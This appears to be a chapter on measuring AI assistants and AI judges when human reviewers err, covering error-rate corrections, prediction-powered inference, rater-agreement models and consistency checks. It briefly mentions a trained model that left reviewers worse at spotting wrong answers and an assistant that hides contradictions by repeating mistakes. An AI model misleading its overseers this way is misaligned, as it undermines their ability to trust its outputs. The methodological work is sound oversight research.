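In the 1,000-answer example, the reviewers flag 105 answers. They catch 60% of flawed answers (their sensitivity) and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones (their false-alarm rate). If every answer were sound, we would expect 50 flags, and each answer that is flawed instead of sound raises that number by 0.55. The reviewers flagged 55 more than that, so about 55 / 0.55 = 100 answers must be flawed, which matches the true prevalence of 10%.

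The correction barely changes the raw figure of 10.5% here. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives an example where it matters more. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had found that a test of this kind detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. At those rates, about seven of the 12 positive results would be false, and the corrected prevalence is 2.4%.

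### Correcting the assistant's score

The same correction applies to the answers that an assistant flags. Assistant X flagged 108 answers, and the reviewers also flagged 54.9 of them on average. If all 108 were sound, the reviewers would have flagged 5.4. Each flawed answer adds 0.55 to that number, so the other 49.5 flags imply that 90 of the 108 answers are flawed. This gives X a precision of 83% (90 of 108) and a sensitivity of 90% (90 of the 100 flawed answers). Both match the true figures, although X scored only 51% and 52% against the reviewers' labels.

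As a formula, the corrected sensitivity is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{P(\text{both flag}) - f\,P(\text{assistant flags})}{P(\text{reviewers flag}) - f} = \frac{0.0549 - 0.05 \times 0.108}{0.105 - 0.05} = 0.90$$

The reviewers' sensitivity, *s*, does not appear because the evaluator divides both the number of flaws that X flagged and the total number of flaws by *s* − *f*, which cancels. This is convenient because measuring *s* requires a key that includes the flaws reviewers tend to miss, while measuring *f* requires only answers known to be sound.

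Precision does depend on *s*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{P(\text{both flag})/P(\text{assistant flags}) - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.508 - 0.05}{0.60 - 0.05} = 0.83$$

If the evaluator wrongly believed that the reviewers caught 70% of flaws, X's corrected precision would fall to 71%, while its corrected sensitivity would stay at 90%.

The sensitivity formula is also very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the evaluator took that rate to be 2% instead of 5%, X's corrected sensitivity would be 62%. At 6%, it would be 108%, which is impossible. Because flaws are so rare in this example, 45 of the reviewers' 105 flags are false alarms, and a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimated number of real flaws the reviewers found. If half the answers were flawed, using 2% instead of 5% would give 86%. Evaluators who can choose the large set should therefore choose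 one in which flaws are common.

Medical researchers have used this sensitivity formula since at least 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a test for precancerous cells that found 65% of the cases identified by biopsy. Biopsy itself has an estimated sensitivity of 74% and an estimated false-alarm rate of 9%. Correcting for those errors raised the test's estimated sensitivity to 89%.

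### When the large set is harder

These corrections assume that reviewers' error rates are the same on both sets, and that their mistakes are conditionally independent of the assistant's. Both assumptions are likely to fail if the large set is harder. It often will be, because it is easier to build an answer key for questions that somebody can settle.

Harder material can change the reviewers' error rates. They may miss more flaws and may flag more sound answers because they cannot follow them. The table shows what happens if the evaluator keeps using the old rates of 60% and 5% and X performs as before.

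| Reviewers on the large set | Estimated prevalence (truly 10%) | X's estimated sensitivity (truly 90%) | X's estimated precision (truly 83%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the calibration set | 10% | 90% | 83% |
| Catch 40% of flaws instead of 60% | 6% | 90% | 53% |
| Wrongly flag 8% of sound answers instead of 5% | 15% | 61% | 84% |
| Both changes | 11% | 52% | 54% |

In the last row, the two changes nearly cancel out, so the estimated prevalence looks right even to an evaluator who roughly knows the true value. But X's corrected scores are about as wrong as its uncorrected ones.

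Differences in difficulty can also break conditional independence. Suppose the calibration set contains only easy flaws, but half the flaws in the large set are hard. The reviewers catch 90% of the easy flaws and 30% of the hard ones, and another assistant, W, catches 95% and 55%. Among flaws of equal difficulty, W's mistakes are independent of the reviewers', so checking the calibration set would reveal no problem. In the large set, however, W and the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, because both miss more of the hard ones. W finds 75% of the flaws, but if its false-alarm rate is 2%, like X's, the formula gives 86%.

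Complete copying is easier to spot because it can produce an impossible score. Assistant Y, which repeats all the reviewers' verdicts, would get a corrected sensitivity of 181%. But an impossible score doesn't prove that the assistant's mistakes are related to the reviewers'. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the formula was accurate when two tests erred independently and performed poorly when their errors were correlated. However, it could also give impossible values for independent tests if fewer than 10% of people had the disease. In real data on tooth decay, with an estimated prevalence of 6%, it gave two devices sensitivities of 104% and 109%.

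Evaluators can reduce both problems by sorting answers by difficulty and correcting each group separately, if the calibration set has enough answers in each group. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, adjusting for the mix of items works if the large set differs only in having more hard items, but fails if people or models behave differently on items of the same kind across the two sets.

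Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the calibration set and the large set differ only in the prevalence of flawed answers. For example, half the answers can be flawed in the calibration set and only a tenth in the large set, as long as the reviewers' two error rates are the same in both.

A judge's error rates may also differ between the models it reviews. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two AI judges put it 12 or 13 points behind. Correcting their verdicts with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 22 or 33 points. The confidence intervals excluded a tie, so the wrong answer looked well supported. The judges were much worse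 at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5, and the correction magnified the resulting error.

Fiedler recommends measuring *s* − *f* separately for each model before sharing any calibration data between them. This is also good advice when the reviewers are human, since reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues became much worse at spotting wrong answers after the model was trained.

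### Uncertainty in the error rates

Even if the error rates carry over, the evaluator has only estimated them. The corrected prevalence has a variance of approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

where *p* is the share of answers that the reviewers flag, *n* is the size of the large set, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of flawed and sound answers in the calibration set. Reviewing more answers shrinks the first term but leaves the other two unchanged.

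The HIV estimate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so its 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because the earlier study tested only 32 people without HIV, one of whom got a false positive.

In the 1,000-answer example, the estimated prevalence of 10% would have a margin of error of 3.5 points if the evaluator knew the reviewers' error rates exactly. With rates measured on 20 flawed and 180 sound answers, the margin grows to 7.4 points. The margin for X's corrected sensitivity grows much more, because that estimate depends strongly on the false-alarm rate.

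| Sound answers used to measure the false-alarm rate | Margin of error with 1,000 answers in the large set | Margin of error with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 51 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 26 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 23 points | 7 points |
| Rate known exactly | 22 points | 2 points |

(These are approximate margins around 90%, and in practice the interval would stop at 100%.)

With only 180 sound answers in the calibration set, the corrected sensitivity is almost useless, however many answers the reviewers label. It would be better to run X on all 200 calibration answers and compare its verdicts directly with the key. Because 20 of those answers are flawed, the margin of error on X's sensitivity would be about 13 points. The correction is more useful when a large earlier study has already measured the reviewers' error rates, or when the answers with a key are unlike those the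 evaluator wants to test the assistant on. But in the second case, the reviewers' error rates may also differ between the two sets of answers.

Evaluators can also make better use of a fixed number of trusted labels by choosing how to divide them between sound and flawed answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the 1,000-answer example, the best calibration set for estimating prevalence would have about four sound answers for every flawed one, while only the sound answers matter for estimating X's sensitivity.

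A simple way to include all this uncertainty is to resample the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of papers and slightly different error rates consistent with those counts. The confidence interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

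Very small calibration sets can make the correction meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected results that used it were negative. Correction is even less useful when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an AI judge reported no defects but people confirmed 23. No correction could have recovered them because there were no flags to adjust.

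### When an automatic judge saves human labels

Evaluators increasingly have an AI judge label the large set and have people label only the calibration set. The same formulas apply, with the judge's error rates in place of the reviewers'. Using a judge is worthwhile only if it takes fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers by hand.

In their work on audits, published in October 2026, Choi and colleagues derive a ratio for comparing the two methods:

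$$\frac{\text{labels for a direct check}}{\text{labels for calibration}} = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(s-f)^2}{\left[\pi\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\pi)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\right]^2}$$

A ratio above 1 means that using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed. The ratio is 0.45 for a judge with the same error rates as the reviewers in the 1,000-answer example, so estimating the prevalence of flaws would take more than twice as many human labels with the judge as without it.

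Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and none did on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

Many of the judges looked accurate, but high accuracy did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate while providing no information. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% accuracy and a ratio of 1.45, which would save about 31% of the labels.

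These ratios are optimistic in some respects, because they assume unlimited judgements and the ideal mix of right and wrong answers in the calibration set. The evaluator could find that mix only by checking extra answers. Once Choi and colleagues included the price of running the judge, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

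But the ratio applies only to the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses human labels solely to measure the judge's error rates. Those labels also show how many of the sampled answers are right, and a method that uses this information can produce a more precise estimate from the same labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe such a method. A judge labels a large random set of *N* answers. For a separate random sample of *n* answers from the same source, the evaluator gets both the judge's label and a human one. The estimate is the judge's average on the large set, minus its average error on the small one:

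$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(J_k - H_k\right)$$

Here *J* is the judge's label and *H* is the human label, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge's labels have the same expected average on both sets, so any bias in them cancels out, leaving the expected human label. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the judge errs or how its mistakes relate to anyone else's.

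The method treats the human labels as correct, so any bias in them remains in the corrected estimate. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of X's flags are real flaws. An AI judge confirms 70% of 10,000 flags. On another 400 flags, the judge confirms 71% and human reviewers confirm 52%. The method subtracts this 19-point difference from 70% and estimates that 51% of X's flags are real flaws. The true share is 83%, so the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth.

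How much the judge helps depends on how closely it agrees with the people:

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } (J-H)}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of } J}{N}}$$

Suppose people confirm half of all flags, and the judge disagrees with them on 8% of flags, equally often in each direction. With 400 human labels and another 10,000 from the judge alone, the margin of error is 2.9 points, compared with 4.9 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 1,100 human labels to get the same margin. If the judge disagreed with people on 25% of flags, using it would not reduce the margin of error.

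*PPI++* (2023) introduces a refinement that protects against poor judges by choosing how much weight, λ, to give them:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on the large set} - \text{judge's average on the small set})$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. When a judge is nearly worthless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the same case, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero and becomes unstable. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the refined method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

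Prediction-powered inference depends more than the Rogan–Gladen formula on how the evaluator chooses the small set. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a tenth of the answers in the large set are flawed. The judge flags 18% of them. If the evaluator builds a small set in which half the answers are flawed, the judge also flags half of that set, so its average error appears to be zero and the estimate stays at 18%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is the correct 10%. Evaluators should use prediction-powered inference when they can label a random sample of the large set, and consider the Rogan–Gladen formula when they can't but have good reason to think the error rates carry over to the large set.

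### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

Sometimes an evaluator needs to decide whether a model meets a threshold, such as failing on fewer than 25% of requests. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test that limits the risk of approving a model that should not pass. People label a small set of answers to measure the judge's error rates. The judge then labels a large set, and the model passes if the judge flags a small enough share of it.

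Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the model failed on exactly 25% of requests, the judge would flag 30% of its answers on average. The evaluator must set the passing mark below 30% to allow for chance, and lower still because the error rates are estimates. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the passing mark is

$$0.30 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{n} + \frac{0.25^2 \times 0.90 \times 0.10}{m_1} + \frac{0.75^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{m_0}}$$

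where *n*, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are again the size of the large set and the numbers of failures and successes in the small one. With 10,000 answers in the large set and 100 in the small one, 20 of them failures, the judge may flag at most 25.0%. The table converts this into the highest estimated failure rate at which a model can pass.

| Information available | Highest failure rate that passes |
|---|---|
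| 100 human labels alone | 17.9% |
| The same labels and a judge with estimated error rates | 18.7% |
| A judge whose error rates are known exactly | 24.1% |

In this example, the judge barely improves on the human labels alone because the evaluator must allow for so much uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the "oracle gap". Closing it requires better knowledge of the judge rather than more answers labelled by the judge.

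Feng and colleagues tried the test on data about toxic comments, hate speech and harmful responses. It kept the rate of wrong approvals at about 5%. It approved more good models than a test based on human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but did worse when the judge was poor. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually approved more of the good models, but the new test reports the judge's error rates explicitly, which helps an evaluator choose a better judge. The evaluator needs separate data for that choice, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration set would raise the risk of a wrong approval.

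The 5% limit is approximate and may not hold if the small set contains only a few failures. It also assumes the human labels are right. If people overlook 40% of the failures, the test may approve a model that fails much more than 25% of the time.

### Correcting the labels behind the judge

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extend their method to imperfect human labels. If people's error rates are known, the evaluator can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to their verdicts just as to a judge's. In the prediction-powered example, the reviewers would confirm an estimated 51% of X's flags. With their sensitivity of 60% and false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of real flaws is

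$$\frac{0.51 - 0.05}{0.60 - 0.05} = 0.84$$

This is close to X's true precision of 83%. The extra step multiplies the margin of error by about 1.8, and any uncertainty about the reviewers' error rates widens it further.

When an evaluator calibrates a judge against human labels, mistakes in those labels also distort the judge's measured error rates. Choi and colleagues show how to recover the judge's true rates if its mistakes are conditionally independent of the human mistakes. Their solution is equivalent to the formula for an assistant's corrected sensitivity, so it fails in the same way when the same answers are hard for both people and the judge. They did not test it on imperfect human labels, since their experiments used the two benchmarks' published answer keys.

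Each correction needs a more reliable source of labels than the one it corrects. If the labellers' error rates are unknown, one human label per answer is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy. The evaluator must then collect several labels per answer, ask experts to settle disagreements, or make further assumptions about how people err.

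## Estimating quality without a trusted reference

When several raters label the same answers, an evaluator can estimate each rater's error rate from the pattern of agreement among them, even if nobody knows which answers are flawed. If raters make mistakes independently, they will rarely flag the same sound answer, so most of the answers they flag together are flawed. A rater who seldom flags the answers that the others flag is probably a poor one.

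Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give an example from medicine where no answer key existed. Three experienced readers separately examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

| Who flagged the X-ray | Number of men |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 |
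| Reader 1 only | 23 |
| Reader 2 only | 59 |
| Reader 3 only | 21 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 |
| All three | 34 |

Readers 1 and 3 both flagged 53 men, about 49 more than we would expect by chance. Readers 2 and 3 both flagged 45, about 39 more than chance. Under conditional independence, the extra agreement between raters *i* and *j* is

$$P(\text{both flag}) - P(i \text{ flags})\,P(j \text{ flags}) = \pi(1-\pi)(s_i - f_i)(s_j - f_j)$$

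where π is prevalence, *s* is sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Reader 3 appears in both comparisons, so dividing one by the other cancels everything except the skill of readers 1 and 2. By this measure (*s* − *f*), reader 1 is about 1.2 times as good as reader 2.

### Guessing the truth, then re-estimating the raters

The standard method for estimating all the error rates at once comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for medical records and tried it on five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. The method alternates between estimating the true answers and re-estimating each rater's error rates. On the X-rays, it works as follows.

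1. Start with the majority vote. At least two readers flagged 76 men, which gives a prevalence of 4.5%. Judged against this vote, readers 1, 2 and 3 have sensitivities of 86%, 75% and 84%, and false-alarm rates of 1.4%, 3.7% and 1.3%.
2. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each man has thickening. Take the 12 men whom readers 1 and 2 flagged and reader 3 passed. This pattern would occur in about 10% of men with thickening and 0.05% of men without it. Allowing for prevalence, each of the 12 has a 90% chance of having thickening. For a man flagged only by reader 2, the chance is 2%.
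3. Re-estimate the readers, counting each man as a fraction of a case. The probabilities add up to 79.7 cases, so prevalence rises to 4.7%. Reader 1 flagged 65.9 of those cases, so that reader's sensitivity falls to 83%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene describe this procedure, the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, as slow but sure. Walter and Irwig fitted the same model to the X-rays and estimated a prevalence of 5.4%, sensitivities of 77%, 64% and 75%, and false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. The majority vote had made all three readers look more sensitive than these estimates, because it treats a man as healthy whenever two readers miss his condition. At the estimated rates, there would be about two men whose thickening all three readers missed.

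### Counting the unknowns

The method fails when only two raters judge a single set of items, as Hui and Walter (1980) show in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Two raters' verdicts can combine in four ways, and the shares of items in each combination must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers. But the two sensitivities, two false-alarm rates and the prevalence make five unknowns, so many different sets of values would fit the data equally well.

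A second set of items with a different prevalence gives three more facts. If the raters' error rates are the same on both sets, it adds only one unknown, the second prevalence, so there are as many facts as unknowns. Adding a third rater instead of a second set also makes the two numbers equal. In general, *R* raters and *S* sets give (2^*R* − 1)*S* facts and 2*R* + *S* unknowns.

| Raters | Sets of items | Unknowns | Facts |
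|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Hui and Walter applied the two-set version to a pair of skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively, close to these estimates, although the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study.

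Having as many equations as unknowns is not enough. If both sets have the same prevalence of flaws, the second adds no new information. A mirror-image solution also always exists, in which "flawed" and "sound" are swapped and every good rater looks like a bad one. The evaluator has to rule it out by assuming that at least one rater does better than chance.

The assumption of equal error rates is harder to meet when the items come from AI systems. An evaluator could easily get two different prevalences by taking answers from a weak model and a strong one, but error rates can also differ between models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against carrying error rates over from one AI agent to another.

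Conditional independence matters even more. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less plausible for people with similar training, and when it fails, the method overestimates the accuracy of raters who share mistakes. Suppose an evaluator combines assistant X from the 1,000-answer example with two reviewers who always agree with each other. Both catch 60% of flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound answers. The only solution, apart from its mirror image, is that both reviewers are perfect and X has a sensitivity of 52%, the same wrong score X got when the evaluator treated the reviewers' labels as the truth.

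Walter and Irwig acknowledge that something similar could have happened with the X-rays. Reader 2 may be less accurate than the other two, or readers 1 and 3 may share mistakes that make reader 2 look worse.

With three raters, fitting the model uses every fact, so none is left to test its assumptions. Four raters leave six spare facts, and an evaluator can check whether the model predicts them. But this check may miss a real problem, and a poor fit does not show what caused it. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a discussion of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, researchers can rarely distinguish between kinds of dependence with ten or fewer tests, even though the kinds lead to substantially different estimates.

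### Flaws that nobody can see

The model can also fit perfectly and still be badly wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, half of them visibly and half subtly. Three raters each catch 90% of the visible flaws. They cannot see the subtle flaws, so they flag those answers 5% of the time, the same rate as for sound answers. Their mistakes are otherwise independent. The average results, rounded to one decimal place, are as follows.

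| Raters who flag the answer | Visibly flawed (50) | Subtly flawed (50) | Sound (900) | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 36.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 36.6 |
| Two | 12.2 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 18.9 |
| One | 1.4 | 6.8 | 121.8 | 130.0 |
| None | 0.1 | 42.9 | 771.6 | 814.6 |

The evaluator sees only the last column. Subtly flawed answers produce the same pattern of flags as sound ones, so the data are exactly what we would expect from 50 flawed answers and 950 sound ones. The model therefore estimates a prevalence of 5% and a sensitivity of 90% for each rater, but the true prevalence is 10%. On average, each rater flags 45 visibly flawed answers and, by chance, 2.5 subtly flawed ones, so their true sensitivity is 47.5%.

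No test of fit would reveal the mistake, because the model's predictions are exactly right. Adding raters with the same blind spot would not reveal it either.

This failure especially underrates an assistant that catches flaws people miss. Suppose the evaluator adds X as a fourth rater. X catches 90% of both kinds of flaw and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, so it flags 45 visible flaws, 45 subtle flaws and 18 sound answers. The model still fits perfectly, but it counts the 45 subtle flaws as false alarms. X's estimated sensitivity is therefore the same as the human raters' (90%), and its estimated false-alarm rate is higher (6.6% against 5%). Its estimated precision is 42%, but its true precision is 83%.

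A second assistant that also detects subtle flaws would at least show that something was wrong. If it had the same error rates as X and made independent mistakes, about 41 of the 950 supposedly sound answers would get flags from both assistants, compared with about four predicted by the model. The evaluator still could not tell from the verdicts whether the assistants had found real flaws or shared a false alarm, so someone would have to investigate those 41 answers, for instance by running the code.

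### Panels of AI judges

Researchers now apply these methods to AI judges, which can label thousands of answers cheaply but often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested whether the Dawid–Skene method could correct for these shared mistakes. The nine judges had to decide how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from or contradicted the other. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, neither the Dawid–Skene method nor giving more accurate judges more weight closed more than 11% of this gap, even when the researchers supplied the correct answers.

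The nine judges' unanimous verdicts were also right less often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent (90.9% of the time, against a predicted 99.99%). *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that disagreement within a panel, a common measure of doubt, is zero when the panel is unanimous, whether the panel is right or wrong.

Verdicts are even more strongly correlated when one judge answers the same question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models decide whether each of 250 answers matched a reference answer. Each model gave ten verdicts per answer under each of three prompt versions, for a total of 52,500. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

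A model that assumes verdicts are independent counts ten identical ones as overwhelming evidence, so it estimates that the judge hardly ever errs. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings and compared its estimates with human labels. It underestimated the judge's total error (the sum of the judge's two error rates) in every setting, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted a wrong answer never contained the figure based on human labels.

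Their alternative gives each answer its own probability of acceptance and estimates how strongly repeated verdicts are correlated, which generally requires at least five verdicts per answer. On the balanced test set, its intervals contained the human figure 90% of the time but were 53 points wide on average. It therefore represents the uncertainty much more accurately but doesn't remove it. In simulations with very strong correlation, it still underestimated the judge's errors considerably.

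The results depended mainly on how much more often a judge accepted right answers than wrong ones.

| Gap between the two acceptance rates | Settings | Average error in the estimated share of right answers | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 points | 14 | 33.5 points | 48% |
| 20 to 50 points | 5 | 12.0 points | 70% |
| 50 to 80 points | 13 | 4.6 points | 85% |
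| Above 80 points | 10 | 2.7 points | 96% |

In seven settings, the judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, and the method ranked the answers worse than chance. All seven used the prompt that withheld the reference answer, so the judges had to solve the problems themselves. Zhang and Martinez recommend using a small labelled sample to estimate how much more often the judges accept right answers than wrong ones before relying on the method. A few human labels can also make the estimated share of right answers much more accurate, but they do little to show which individual answers are right.

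### Ranking without knowing the judge

An evaluator who only wants to know which of several models is best needs less information. Vossler and colleagues use geometry to explain why a yes/no judge that beats chance can rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. The share of a model's answers that the judge approves lies between the judge's approval rate for bad answers and its approval rate for good ones. The better the model, the closer this share is to the rate for good answers, so the evaluator can rank the models without knowing either rate.

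With three levels, each model is a point inside a triangle whose corners describe the judge's behaviour. The same points can fit inside different triangles, and the models' order can depend on which triangle is used. For example, suppose a judge gives two models these ratings.

| Judge's rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw (1 point) | 15% | 36% |
| Minor flaw (2 points) | 70% | 24% |
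| Sound (3 points) | 15% | 40% |

If the judge is always right, B leads A by 2.04 points to 2.00. But if the judge mistakes a quarter of serious flaws for minor ones, 20% of A's answers and 48% of B's are seriously flawed, and A leads by 1.95 to 1.92. The evaluator cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the judge is always right or makes these mistakes.

Vossler and colleagues therefore varied their assumptions about the judges to see whether the ranking of models changed. On three of five benchmarks it barely changed, even when they allowed the judges to treat different models very differently. The rankings were less stable on MMLU-Pro and on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems where many models had similar scores. Allowing for doubt about the judges also made the uncertainty estimates more realistic. On MMLU-Pro, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rank for all 19 models,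 while intervals that accounted only for the choice of questions did so for 47% of them.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no one knows the right answer, but several people each know part of it. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

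Suppose an assistant has to say which of four components caused each of a series of software failures. For each failure, the evaluator picks a component at random and asks its engineer whether it caused the failure. If the engineer says yes, the evaluator has the right answer; otherwise, the evaluator knows only that one of the other three components caused the failure.

When the assistant is wrong, it has blamed one of three innocent components. Because the evaluator chose at random, the component that the engineer ruled out is equally likely to be any of the three. The evaluator therefore sees only a third of the assistant's errors. With *K* options, if the assistant gives the ruled-out answer at rate *q*, then

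$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)\,q$$

If engineers rule out a component in 400 cases and the assistant had blamed that component in 40 of them, *q* is 0.1 and the assistant's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%.

These partial answers carry less information than full ones. In this example, the margin of error is about 9 points, compared with 4.5 points for 400 full answers. Matching that precision would take about 3.9 times as many cases. Adding the roughly 133 failures for which an engineer said yes would reduce the margin to about 6 points. The number of partial answers needed grows quickly with the number of options. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, an evaluator would need 71 partial answers to replace each full one.

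Yin and colleagues tested the formula on several benchmarks. On medical exam questions, it estimated GPT-5-nano's accuracy at 92.7%, the same figure the full answer key gave. On a set of financial reports with 16 possible industries, the estimates were much less stable. The researchers generated all the partial answers from known correct ones, so the experiments test the formula but not whether real specialists would be reliable.

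Specialists' mistakes could distort the estimate considerably. If 5% of the engineers' denials were wrong, the assistant would seem 61% accurate instead of 70%, because the formula triples the effect of each apparent error. The random choice is also essential. If engineers spoke up only when their component was obviously not at fault, the assistant would rarely have blamed it, and its accuracy would look too high. The method also doesn't suit open-ended tasks that an evaluator cannot turn into a choice between fixed options.

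### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator can also find mistakes without a human judging whether each answer is correct. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for answers that cannot all be right. Suppose a critic calls a function secure, then calls the same function insecure after someone renames its variables. One verdict must be wrong, and a reviewer can see this without being able to judge the function's security.

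The approach found errors even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, turning or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Yet Leela's assessments of the original and the turned or mirrored board differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A targeted search found up to nine times as many failures as random testing.

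Language models contradicted themselves much more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, which should add up to 100%. In 10.9% of cases, the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

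For yes/no verdicts, a contradiction rate puts a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose an evaluator gives a critic pairs of answers that must have the same correct verdict. Each contradiction contains exactly one wrong verdict, so

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{share of pairs with a contradiction}}{2} + \text{share of pairs with both verdicts wrong}$$

The check measures only the first term. If a critic is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, it contradicts itself on 18% of pairs. A critic that is wrong on 30% of pairs, but always in the same way, never contradicts itself, so choosing the more consistent critic would mean three times as many mistakes. A critic that made the same mistake as Ana about the "starts with" check could approve every version of the insecure function and still pass every test of this kind. A critic that approved everything could pass them too.

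Training an assistant to be consistent may make this problem worse, because the assistant can remove a contradiction by repeating a mistake instead of correcting it. An assistant that improves on one check may also not improve on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, large errors in the totals fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases. But large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

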